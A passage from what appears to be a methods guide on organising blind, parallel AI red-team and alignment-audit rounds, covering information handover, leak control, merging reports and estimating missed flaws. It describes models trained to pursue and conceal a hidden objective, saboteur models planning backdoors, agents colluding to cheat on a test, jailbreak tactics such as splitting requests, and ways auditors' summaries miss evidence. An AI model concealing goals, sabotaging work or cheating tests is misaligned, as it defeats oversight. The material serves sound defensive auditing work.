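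The rule can't explain everything. The English second readers followed recalls but not all-clears. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, they recalled about 2.3% of women attending a first screening, whether or not they were blinded. The Dutch figures suggest that readers there did follow all-clears. The English comparison is also weaker, because most centres used only one of the two arrangements and may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though the second reader had not yet made a decision they could copy. They may have read differently when they knew a colleague would see their answer. Still, at the six centres that used both arrangements, blinding was again associated with fewer recalls.

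Too many of the technologists' warnings were false alarms. Tanya Geertse told Lorenz (2021), in *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation*, that technologists are sometimes too sensitive and that extra information can make radiologists less sure of themselves. How much a later reviewer gains from seeing earlier work depends on how good that work is.

A search for unknown flaws resembles the first Dutch programme because one team's finding is enough, so an earlier team's report that it found nothing is the most dangerous thing to show a later team. Disputes over a flaw's severity are more like the English programme if a third party settles them. A later reviewer who copies an exaggerated rating leaves no dispute to settle, so the arbitrator never sees the rating.

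The word "independent" can be misleading in this literature. Coolen and colleagues use it as another name for non-blinded double reading, in which the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. The English researchers write that two readers assessed the images independently, though for about two-thirds of the women the second reader could see the first reader's decision. "Blinded" can be misleading too. The radiologists Coolen and colleagues describe as blinded didn't know each other's decisions but did know what the technologist thought. It is safer to ask exactly what each reviewer knew and when they learned it.

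### Evidence that seeing earlier work can help

Programmers reviewing one another's code can usually see earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such comments influence what later reviewers find. They gave 85 developers code with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted how many in each group found the other two bugs.

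In one version, the comment described a failure to handle a missing input, a mistake that reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw it, 13 found the second bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the other version, the comment described an ordinary logical slip and made no clear difference. Ten of the 22 developers who saw that comment found the similar bug, as did 8 of the 25 who didn't see it.

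Spadini and colleagues had expected the comments to distract people from the unrelated bug, but they found no significant sign of this. They conclude that comments work as helpful reminders. Their evidence that comments remind people is strong, but their evidence that comments don't distract is much weaker. In the version with the rarely considered mistake, 67% of the developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The researchers argue that a larger experiment would at most have revealed a trivial effect, but a drop of 15 percentage points would matter to an organiser whose main aim is to find unknown flaws.

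The result suggests that a hint is worth passing on if the team would never have thought of it, for example that models sometimes fail in Welsh. Telling experienced testers that role-play prompts work against a model probably adds little.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for a similar effect at ICML, a large machine learning conference where reviewers write separate reviews and then discuss each paper online. For 1,544 papers, many of them borderline, the researchers randomly chose whether to ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. If reviewers tend to follow whoever speaks first, papers should do better when the most positive reviewer opens.

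The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group with positive openers and 25% of those in the group with negative openers. The difference could easily be chance, and herding would have led to more acceptances in the positive group. The experiment did change who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, openers in the positive group had given the paper an average of 4.0 beforehand, and those in the negative group 2.8. During the discussion, reviewers moved towards the average of the original scores, whoever had started.

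This is good evidence that the opening speaker matters little once everybody has formed and recorded an opinion. It does not apply to reviewers who see another verdict before forming their own, because every reviewer at ICML had already submitted a review. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that those early opinions may have anchored the reviewers and protected them from the first speaker's influence.

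They also cite a less reassuring study of reviewers judging the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led people to the right answer, the pairs should have moved closer together too. So an organiser shouldn't treat agreement that appears only after teams have talked as strong evidence that they are right.

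### Examine, record, then open

Forensic scientists have a compromise between showing a reviewer everything and hiding everything. A mistaken fingerprint identification greatly strengthened the case for it. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search produced a list of possible matches, and an FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of the unit both knew this conclusion when they agreed with it.

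In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert then examined the prints and also declared a match. That same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was free the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

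Four experts had agreed on the wrong answer. The US Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2006, found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, so the first examiner might have erred under any procedure. But the examiners had also reasoned backwards: after finding some real similarities, they began to see other details of Mayfield's print in unclear parts of the print from the bag. The later examiners weren't much of a check because they already knew their colleague's answer. Afterwards the FBI began requiring examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, and it introduced blind verification for some cases.

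Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic experts, and several colleagues developed this idea into a general procedure in 2015 and called it linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. Any other relevant information comes later, in a planned order. The examiner may revise the first analysis, within limits, but has to keep the original and record every change. An expanded version from 2021 orders information by how relevant it is, how objective it is, and how strongly it might bias the examiner, so relevant, objective facts come before other people's opinions.

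The Dutch screening programme has since moved to a very similar procedure for its technologists' warnings. Lorenz reports that radiologists now read the images first, see any warning immediately afterwards, and can then change their decision. Geertse said research was still needed to show whether this works better.

One weakness of the procedure is that a reviewer who has committed to a conclusion in writing may defend it against good evidence. But the organiser can see this happening, because both the original conclusion and the later evidence are in the file. If a reviewer reads the earlier verdict first, nobody can find out afterwards what they would have thought without it.

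### A handover list for red teams

The same sequence works for AI red teams, with the earlier teams' findings taking the place of the suspect's fingerprint. The list below is for a later team searching for unknown flaws.

| When | What the later team receives |
|---|---|
| At the start | The model version, the level of access and the safeguards that are switched on; the rules of engagement; the kinds of harm in scope; the severity scale, with invented examples; general testing tools; known faults in the test setup |
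| After it files its first report | Earlier teams' prompts and the model's responses, without ratings or comments; lists of failed attempts; any special tools that earlier teams built |
| After it has rated those examples itself | Earlier severity ratings, with the reasons for them |
| Last | Earlier teams' overall conclusions; their advice about release; the developer's own conclusions |

The first row contains what a team can't work without. Its severity scale uses invented examples because real ones would reveal earlier findings. Faults in the test setup, such as a filter that crashes, also belong in this row because a second team could lose a day to one without learning anything.

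Special tools are shared later because they reveal the earlier team's ideas. If Team C receives a script that translates every prompt into 40 languages, it will know where Team B found its flaws. Lists of failed attempts save time, but they are also shared later because a note such as "we tried splitting requests and it didn't work" may put a team off an attack that would have worked with a little more patience.

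The organiser should share evidence before ratings, and ratings before conclusions, for the reason the ten sign-offs illustrate. A team that reads a prompt and the response can judge the flaw for itself, but if it sees only "severity 4 out of 5", it has to accept the number or argue with it. The organiser should also withhold the number of flaws that earlier teams found, because a team told that "the last group found nothing" knows the verdict before opening any file. Where possible, the organiser should withhold those teams' names too.

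It is better to unseal earlier findings when the later team files its report than on a fixed date, which could let a team running late read them before it reports. A report that the team found nothing also counts. Nobody has established how long the sealed period should be. A reasonable approach is to give most of the time to sealed testing if the organiser mainly wants new flaws, and less if the aim is to learn how far known flaws extend.

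In the staged review of the chat assistant, nobody tried splitting requests. If the other teams' reports on languages were sealed until Wednesday, Team C could spend Monday and Tuesday testing without having read them. It might find the splitting trick, as it did in the blind round, and file it on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday it would open the earlier prompts and start on the universal jailbreak, but it might not finish because it would have three days instead of five.

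A coordinator who has read everything can reduce the waste. When Team C submits the story trick, the coordinator can say that it is already on file, and the team can move on. This reveals part of the earlier work, but only a flaw that Team C has already found.

The first report must stay as it was, with later changes recorded in a separate log. Each entry should give the time, what the team opened, what it changed and why. An entry might read, "Wednesday, 10:00. Opened Team A's Welsh prompts. Raised our rating for attacks in other languages from 2 to 4, because one response contained working code." The working code is a good reason to change the rating. If a team moves from 2 to 4 after seeing only Team A's rating of 4, the organiser should ask what new evidence it had.

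The organiser should also mark each flaw as found before or after the opening. Only flaws from before the opening count towards overlap.

Someone outside the later team should hold the sealed files and record who opens them. In the English screening software, the second reader could switch the blinding off. Even without that setting, a reader could have looked through the paper notes, though few would have had the time. A later red team could similarly learn of earlier findings through shared chat channels, descriptive file names or a talkative project manager.

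Reviewers who are confirming a repair or judging the developer's tests need some of the sealed material from the first day. The seal applies only to reviewers, so if Team A finds a flaw that could cause serious harm, the organiser should tell the developer immediately. If the developer then repairs the model during the review, the organiser has to tell Team B that the version has changed, but doesn't have to say why.

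## Running a blind parallel round on a language model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is the fullest account of a blind round on a language model. Anthropic published it in March 2025. It describes a game in which the organisers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four teams of auditors tried to work out what it was. An information barrier kept the auditors from learning about the objective or the special training. Because the organisers knew the answer, they could tell when a team had failed, which is rarely possible in a real review.

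Confusingly, Marks and colleagues call the organisers the "red team" and the auditors "blue teams", although the auditors were the ones looking for flaws.

### A model with a planted flaw

Developers often train a chatbot using a second AI model, called a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to aim for high scores even when users would dislike the answers, and this was the hidden objective in the game.

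The organisers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about an Oxford study of these mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also came to exploit the other five in 45% of the answers where it had the chance, up from 17% originally, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective, and the success rate of prompts designed to expose it fell from about 40% to 3%.

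The auditors received a letter from a fictional company asking them to audit a model before its release. They had about a day to look for anything worrying. They then had about two days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other habits with the same cause. A report passed if it identified the cause and more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

Some teams could use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The times below are how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented mistakes.

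| Team | Access | Route | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | A feature that led to the invented documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | A catalogue of odd habits, then a feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, without sparse autoencoders | Suspicious replies, then a search of the training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only, as an outside customer would have | Never found the objective | More than 14 | More than 70 |

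### Three routes to the same documents

The successful teams all had a sample of about 4.5 million passages from the training text, of which roughly 450 came from the invented documents. An auditor on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviours", a phrase from the game's instructions, and looked at which features became active. One of them led him to the documents. Team 2 chatted with the model, listed its odd habits, gave it the list and found a similar feature. Team 3 collected hundreds of replies and noticed that some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training text for those words when a search for two unusual names found one of the documents.

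When three teams reach the same cause by three routes, it is very likely to be the real one. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that they would succeed on another model, because all three routes ended at the same few hundred documents. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary semantic search of the training text for Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. That search didn't use the audited model at all, so a simpler method could have replaced the most sophisticated route in the game. In a real model, a bad objective probably won't come with documents that explain it. An organiser who receives matching reports should therefore ask what evidence each team relied on.

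Blind teams can also follow the same false lead. Two teams noticed that the model treated 2025 as the current year and spent time investigating, but this was only a side effect of the invented documents.

### Why the game can't separate access from blinding

Team 4 was the only team that failed and the only one without the training data, which was probably the main reason it failed. Marks and colleagues thought it had too many explanations to choose from. For instance, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit directly, whereas the other teams could see from the training examples that not all of the habits were demonstrated there.

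But Team 4 was also the only team with members from outside Anthropic, and it had one day for the second part instead of two. Nor did the missing data make the task impossible. Team 3 had learned its key words just by sampling the model's replies, and the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it directly.

Without the training data, Team 4 had nothing to search and didn't know what the developer had trained the model on. Only one team lacked the data, so nobody can tell which of these mattered more. The effect of blinding the teams from each other is also unknown, because all four worked without a handover and there was no team that had seen another's findings to compare them with.

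A fair test of blinding would need many pairs of teams with equal access and skill, one blind and one given earlier findings, because luck and skill vary widely. Before the game, a researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tried a prototype and failed after nine hours, while the auditor on Team 1 needed only 90 minutes.

Blinding did matter for judging techniques. After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing methods while knowing the answer, and they admit that a blind auditor might never have thought of some of the queries that worked.

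### How the barrier nearly failed

The organisers had planned for one team with sparse autoencoders. On the first day, an auditor in New York found the documents at 10:49 a.m. Most of his team was in California, where it was 7:49 and few were awake. The organisers split the team in two. The New York auditor and everyone who had seen his solution became Team 1, with four members, and the other six became Team 2.

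If he had made the discovery three hours later, his colleagues would probably have read about it at once, and Team 2 would not have found its separate route. The barrier around the organisers had held. The danger came from a team member sharing his findings with his teammates, as team members normally should.

Because of the split, Team 1's time is the fastest result among ten people who started on the same team, so it is a poor guide to how long such a team usually needs.

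The two new teams were also linked through their software. One member of Team 1 had helped build the tool that Team 2 relied on most. During the game he kept its servers running and also helped Team 1 analyse the documents. Marks and colleagues report no leak through him, but a careless hint while he was fixing a fault could have ended Team 2's search.

The files also contained two other unintended clues. The organisers had meant to delete the model's private planning notes from the training examples but missed 44 out of about 70,000, and Team 2 found and used some of them. Team 3's lucky name search worked because the AI that wrote the invented documents kept reusing the same names. Neither clue seems to have decided the result, but the organisers had prepared the material containing both and could have checked it.

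They were more careful about scoring. They didn't tell the auditors that finding the documents would stop the clock, since that would have revealed that one discovery could solve the whole puzzle.

### Planning for leaks

Each team needs its own chat channel, folders and test accounts. Technical support should go through a coordinator or staff who haven't seen any findings. Anthropic's organisers had one adviser inside the barrier and a main contact outside it, which let them arrange the tools without revealing what the auditors would look for.

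Members of a team should normally share what they find with each other. But anyone who discovers something that might settle the main question should tell the coordinator before telling the others, so that the coordinator can decide whether to split the team. Applying this rule to every minor flaw would slow everyone down.

The time difference saved Anthropic's game by accident, but an organiser can stagger teams across time zones on purpose. If Team A starts several hours before Team B, the coordinator has a chance to contain a leak before Team B begins. However, the delay also gives news more time to reach Team B, so Team A has to keep quiet until Team B has filed its report. Both teams should get the same number of working hours, and someone has to be on duty whenever either is testing.

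The coordinator should also record who has seen what. In the chat-assistant example, an entry might read, "Monday, 11:20. Two members of Team B opened Team A's Welsh prompts in a shared folder." Without that entry, the organiser might later count the flaw with Welsh prompts as one that both teams had found separately.

It is best to agree on what happens after a leak before anyone starts testing. The split that Anthropic's organisers improvised is a good model:

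1. Ask the person who made or leaked the discovery to stop sharing it, and list everyone who has seen it.
2. Move those people into a separate group, with its own channel.
3. Let the others carry on, without telling them why the team has split. "Somebody has already solved it" is a clue.
4. Have the exposed group find out how far the leaked flaw extends. Their later findings still need fixing, but they don't count towards overlap.
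5. If the leak has reached everybody, continue as a sequential review and call it that in the final report.

AI testers also need to be kept from communicating. Putting each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, may not be enough. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test.

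### Ten AI auditors and one answer

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that played the 2025 game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. The agent solved the game in 13% of its runs and often fixed on an early hypothesis, as human testers can. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which solved the game 42% of the time.

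According to Boyer's (2025) notes for a reading group, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the pooling agent behind the 42% started with ten reports chosen at random, and each of the original runs took between three and eight hours.

If one run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, then

P(at least one of 10 runs succeeds) = 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 = 75%

This formula was far too optimistic for human teams looking for many faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. It should work much better here because there is only one flaw to find and every run uses the same agent, so the runs differ only by chance.

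So about three times out of four, the ten reports should have included at least one from a run that had solved the game. Yet the pooling agent got the answer only 42% of the time, about as often as four runs would if somebody could recognise a correct report whenever one appeared. The pooling agent therefore successfully used a correct report in at most 56% of the cases where it had one, even if it never solved the game on its own. An organiser who budgets for ten agents should set aside some of the money for checking their reports.

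Both percentages may be too high for a new model. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, and although it took steps against overfitting, it warns that the results may be unrepresentative. The people improving the agents knew the answer, even though the agents hadn't seen it. A real review could have the same problem if somebody who already knows about a flaw writes the testing agents' instructions.

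### Do copies of one model count as separate teams?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly opposing AI regulation. The four models with each behaviour differed in how they were trained to have it and to conceal it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

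With ordinary chat tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In another setup, it could also read transcripts of test conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had already held with the model. Its overall success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%, but it found different things.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat tools only | Chat tools and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
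| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

For these two behaviours alone, and assuming that all four versions of each are equally hard, two chat-only runs would both miss a behaviour 27% of the time, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. One chat-only run and one run with the transcripts would both miss it 15% of the time. Two runs with the transcripts would do about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain here comes from not relying on chat alone.

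The animal welfare result is a little surprising because agents with the transcripts still had all the chat tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard scenarios are narrow and mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. The transcripts may have distracted the agents from everything else, as an earlier team's report can distract a later reviewer.

Agents with the wrong tools almost never detected some behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model whose opposition to AI regulation the chat-only agent missed in all 16 runs. When the agent also had a tool that puts the model's internal activity into words, it succeeded in 88% of runs. The 16 failures don't prove that the chat-only agent could never succeed, since an agent with a 17% success rate would fail all 16 runs about 5% of the time. But an organiser who received 16 reports with no mention of the behaviour might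 well believe that 16 teams had cleared the model.

Copies with the same instructions and tools should therefore count as one team that gets several tries. More tries help only with flaws that the agent finds some of the time. In a similar case in Boyer's notes, Anthropic's agent investigated ten models with planted quirks, 50 times each. It failed to identify two of the quirks, cheating on coding tests and deliberately doing poor research. Another Anthropic agent, which wrote tests for quirks it already knew about, also failed on those two.

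Copies with different tools come closer to being separate teams, provided they use the tools. In AuditBench, the agents often tried an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. An organiser who assigns methods to agents should check the logs to confirm that each one followed its method. A model from another developer would probably add more variety than another copy, but AuditBench used a single investigator model to compare tools, so it didn't measure how much more.

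Choosing the tool with the best average is risky, because its advantage may depend on how the target model was trained. In AuditBench, the three best sets of tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and they succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs. Most of their advantage over other tools came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger secrecy training.

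In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they rebuilt the 2025 game's model from Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Two questioning methods had made the original model reveal information about its secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. After secrecy training, the rebuilt model almost never revealed any under either method.

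A human auditor can add a lot to a set of agents. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second blind game, with five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and two were harmless. The automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations sorted all five models correctly within two hours. He would have had a 1 in 32 chance of doing that by guessing, or 1 in 10 if he knew that there were three saboteurs.

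The two harmless models are worth copying in other blind exercises. Without them, an auditor who distrusts every model would get a perfect score.

### The steps of a blind round

Before the round starts, the organiser appoints a coordinator who belongs to none of the teams, opens the record of who has seen what and settles the leak plan. The round then runs in this order:

1. Send every team the same brief at the same time. It should cover the scope, the rules, the severity scale and the format of the report, without hinting at suspected flaws. Someone should read it purely for clues, because a phrase in the instructions was enough to inspire Team 1's winning search. If one team asks a question, the coordinator should send the answer to all of them, worded so that it doesn't reveal what the first team is trying.

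2. Give every team equal access. This includes the number of queries, the working hours and any training data, as well as the model itself. The organiser should note any exception in the final report, such as a team whose assigned method requires the model's internals.

3. Fix the model version. The filters, settings and standing instructions around the model have to stay the same too, since changing any of them can create or remove a flaw. If the developer has to repair something urgently, it can repair a separate copy while the teams finish with the old one. The organiser should keep the old version afterwards to check the reported flaws.

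4. Seal the reports. Each team sends its report to the coordinator, including its failed attempts and anything it found but couldn't explain. Team 4 noticed that the model, when asked to rate its own tendency to flatter, gave itself 8.5 out of 10 on average. That wasn't a solution, but it was a good clue. Apart from warnings about serious harm, which go straight to the developer, nobody should read another team's report yet.

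5. Hold every team to the same deadline. A team that finds a serious flaw on the first morning should keep testing, because a real model may have others. If staggered starts make a single closing time unfair, each team can stop after the same number of working hours, with all the reports staying sealed until the last one arrives. If a report is very late, the organiser can leave it out of the blind comparison and open the rest.

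## Merging the reports and estimating what every team missed

After the last team files its report, the coordinator copies every finding into one list, with the team's name, the prompt, the model's response and the team's severity rating. The list should come straight from the written reports, because people forget or withhold findings in meetings. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier trial in which graduate students inspected documents alone and then met to pool what they had found. The meetings produced a few new defects, but these gains were offset by "meeting losses", defects that somebody had found beforehand and never reported to the group. Every finding should stay on the coordinator's list until somebody has tested it.

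### Reproducing each finding

Someone outside the team that reported a flaw should repeat the attack on the same version of the model, because the reported success may be a mistake. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When people read the responses, most turned out to be refusals. The scoring program had counted them as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

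Suppose a scorer recognises a real success with chance η and wrongly counts a harmless response as a success with chance φ. If a share π of all attempts really succeed, then

P(real, given a reported success) = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that the simple scorers in most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of real successes (η = 0.9) and wrongly flag about 30% of failed attempts (φ = 0.3). If one attempt in ten really succeeds, only 25% of the reported successes are real. Catching every real success would raise that share to just 27%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 91%. Thousands of automated reports are too many to check by hand, so *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts audit a sample drawn from different groups of reports to estimate the share of false alarms.

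The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real flaw because it doesn't reappear. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. As *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out, a run of safe answers therefore doesn't mean the chance of a harmful one is zero. If an attack works 5% of the time, all ten of ten repeats will fail in 60% of cases, and it takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Attackers can keep trying, so an attack that works one time in 20 may be serious. It is better to record "worked 3 times out of 60" than "confirmed". If a finding can't be reproduced at all, the coordinator should ask the team for its exact settings before marking it as doubtful.

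### Deciding when two reports describe one flaw

A reasonable rule is that two reports describe the same flaw if one repair would stop both attacks. Until the repair exists, applying the rule is partly guesswork. For example, Welsh and Breton prompts might succeed for the same reason, or the developer might fix one and find that the other still works. The organiser should write down the rule, with invented examples, before opening the reports. Two people can then match the findings separately, without seeing which team reported each one.

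Existing labels are a poor substitute. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied how often two parties separately report the same security flaw. Its first version relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug database for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. For some of those duplicates, one person or Google's automated testing system had reported the same bug twice. One bug had two labelled duplicates, but the first concerned a different program and nobody could reproduce the second. After the researchers rechecked their data, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

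Red-team reports can go wrong in the same way. A flaw that one team files three times is one finding by one team, and so is a flaw filed by several identical copies of an AI agent.

### Findings that only one team made

Suppose three teams each have a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. At least one team will find it 49% of the time, and in 79% of those cases only one will. If each team had an 80% chance, that share would fall to about 10%. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the hard-to-find flaws and keep most of the easy ones. Teams that didn't report a flaw also shouldn't be counted as voting against it, because they may never have tried the attack.

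False alarms also tend to come from one team, since a faulty scorer or a misread answer usually affects only the team that made the mistake. So the number of teams that report a finding is a poor guide to whether it is real, and the coordinator has to test the finding.

Lone findings are common in computer security, even for serious flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined about 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 flaws reported to software developers, nearly all of high or critical severity.

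| Source | Flaws | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's secret stockpile | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, about 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | All four together | 12.7% |

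The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often outsiders found and published a flaw that one private group already had. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever any two parties reported the same flaw, which gives more chances for a match. The private group's flaws were also exploitable, and may have been harder to find than those in the developers' databases. Herr and colleagues add that the RAND figures rest on few cases, since only about 127 flaws had accurate dates.

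Herr and colleagues' own figures are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has published a fix, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded. Some rediscoveries made before the fix go unrecorded too. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one in its records. Herr and colleagues reject RAND's figure as too low, but both estimates could be roughly right for the flaws they cover.

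The most serious flaws may be the least likely to be found twice. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity tiers. An organiser who required a second team to confirm each finding could therefore lose the most serious flaws.

Neither study can show how many flaws remain, because nobody recorded how many people were looking or how hard they tried.

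### Rating severity and settling disagreements

Google rates a Chrome flaw as critical if it lets an attacker run code on a user's computer, with the user's privileges, during ordinary browsing. The rating may drop to high if unusual circumstances limit the danger. A scale for AI models can likewise describe what an attacker gains and what could stop them. For instance, a prompt that anyone can copy to get working malware might be critical, while one that works only for an expert programmer might be high. Some disagreement will remain. Herr and colleagues consider such ratings largely subjective and expect disputes over Chromium's to continue.

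Two people who didn't find the flaw should each read the prompt and the response and rate the flaw independently, before they see the team's rating or each other's. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the malware runs, somebody should test it. If they agree on the facts but not on how much those facts matter, an arbitrator should decide after seeing the evidence and both raters' reasons, but not which team found the flaw.

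Arbitration in the Dutch breast screening research removed false alarms but also missed some real cancers. A red team's arbitrator should therefore be able to lower a finding's rating but not delete a finding that has been reproduced. The list should keep the earlier ratings and the reason for the change. Then, if the developer later learns that a flaw is worse than it looked, nobody has to rediscover it.

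### How a summary can lose the evidence

The blind game with five models, which Treutlein and colleagues published in January 2026, also shows that evidence of a flaw can be lost after an auditor finds it. The automated auditor's summaries and scores for individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but it exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The overall report left out the evidence against the other two, one of which had written in its reasoning that its real hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models.

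Averages can hide a few terrible conversations. If 1,980 conversations score 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour and 20 score 10, the average is 2.08. In the game, all five models misbehaved in ordinary ways more often than Anthropic's released models do, which made the sabotage harder to see. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as a released one.

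The researcher who recovered this evidence found many examples in conversations that scored high for unprompted bizarre behaviour. He was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur, and his suspicion of each harmless model was below 50%. He still didn't find everything. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, but this was discovered outside the game.

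A coordinator merging several teams' reports should do the same, reading each team's worst examples in full before reading any summary. The final report should include the prompts and responses for the worst findings, unless they are too dangerous to circulate. Averages are still worth keeping because, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, a model could sabotage work through what look like honest mistakes. No single conversation would then prove sabotage, and auditors might have to look at the model's average performance instead.

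### Estimating the total from the overlap

In capture–recapture, biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two blind teams, the flaws Team A found are the marked animals and Team B's report is the second catch.

Suppose Team A reports 20 flaws, Team B reports 15, and 5 are the same. Team B found a quarter of Team A's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 15 are a quarter of the total:

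Estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams have seen 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so by this estimate another 30 remain.

The simple formula tends to come out too high when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the teams share no flaws. The usual remedy is Chapman's correction:

Estimated total = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (5 + 1) − 1 = 55

That leaves an estimated 25 flaws undiscovered, with a standard deviation of about 14. Even if every assumption holds, the total could easily be anywhere from the 30 already found to more than 80. The estimate also depends heavily on how the coordinator matched the reports. Treating one more pair of reports as the same flaw would have lowered the corrected total to 47, and treating one pair fewer as the same would have raised it to 66.

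Both formulas assume that finding a flaw is no easier for Team B if Team A has found it. In practice the expected overlap is

Share found by both = (share A finds) × (share B finds) + covariance

This is the same covariance as in Littlewood and Miller's model of teams with different methods. When it is positive, the teams tend to miss the same flaws, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low, while a negative covariance makes the estimate too high.

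The earlier example of a model with 100 flaws, half of them easy and half hard, shows how large these errors can be. Two pairs of teams test the model, and each team finds 40 flaws. The teams in one pair use the same method, while those in the other have opposite strengths.

| | Found by both | Seen in all | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 25 | 55 | 64 | 9 | 45 |
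| Opposite strengths | 7 | 73 | 229 | 156 | 27 |

The pair that uses the same method appears to have found almost all the flaws, but it has missed nearly half. The pair with opposite strengths has done much better, even though it appears to have found only a small share. Dividing the scope between teams also makes their work look less complete than it is. If Team A tests only for cyberattacks and Team B only for biological weapons, their findings will barely overlap, however few flaws remain.

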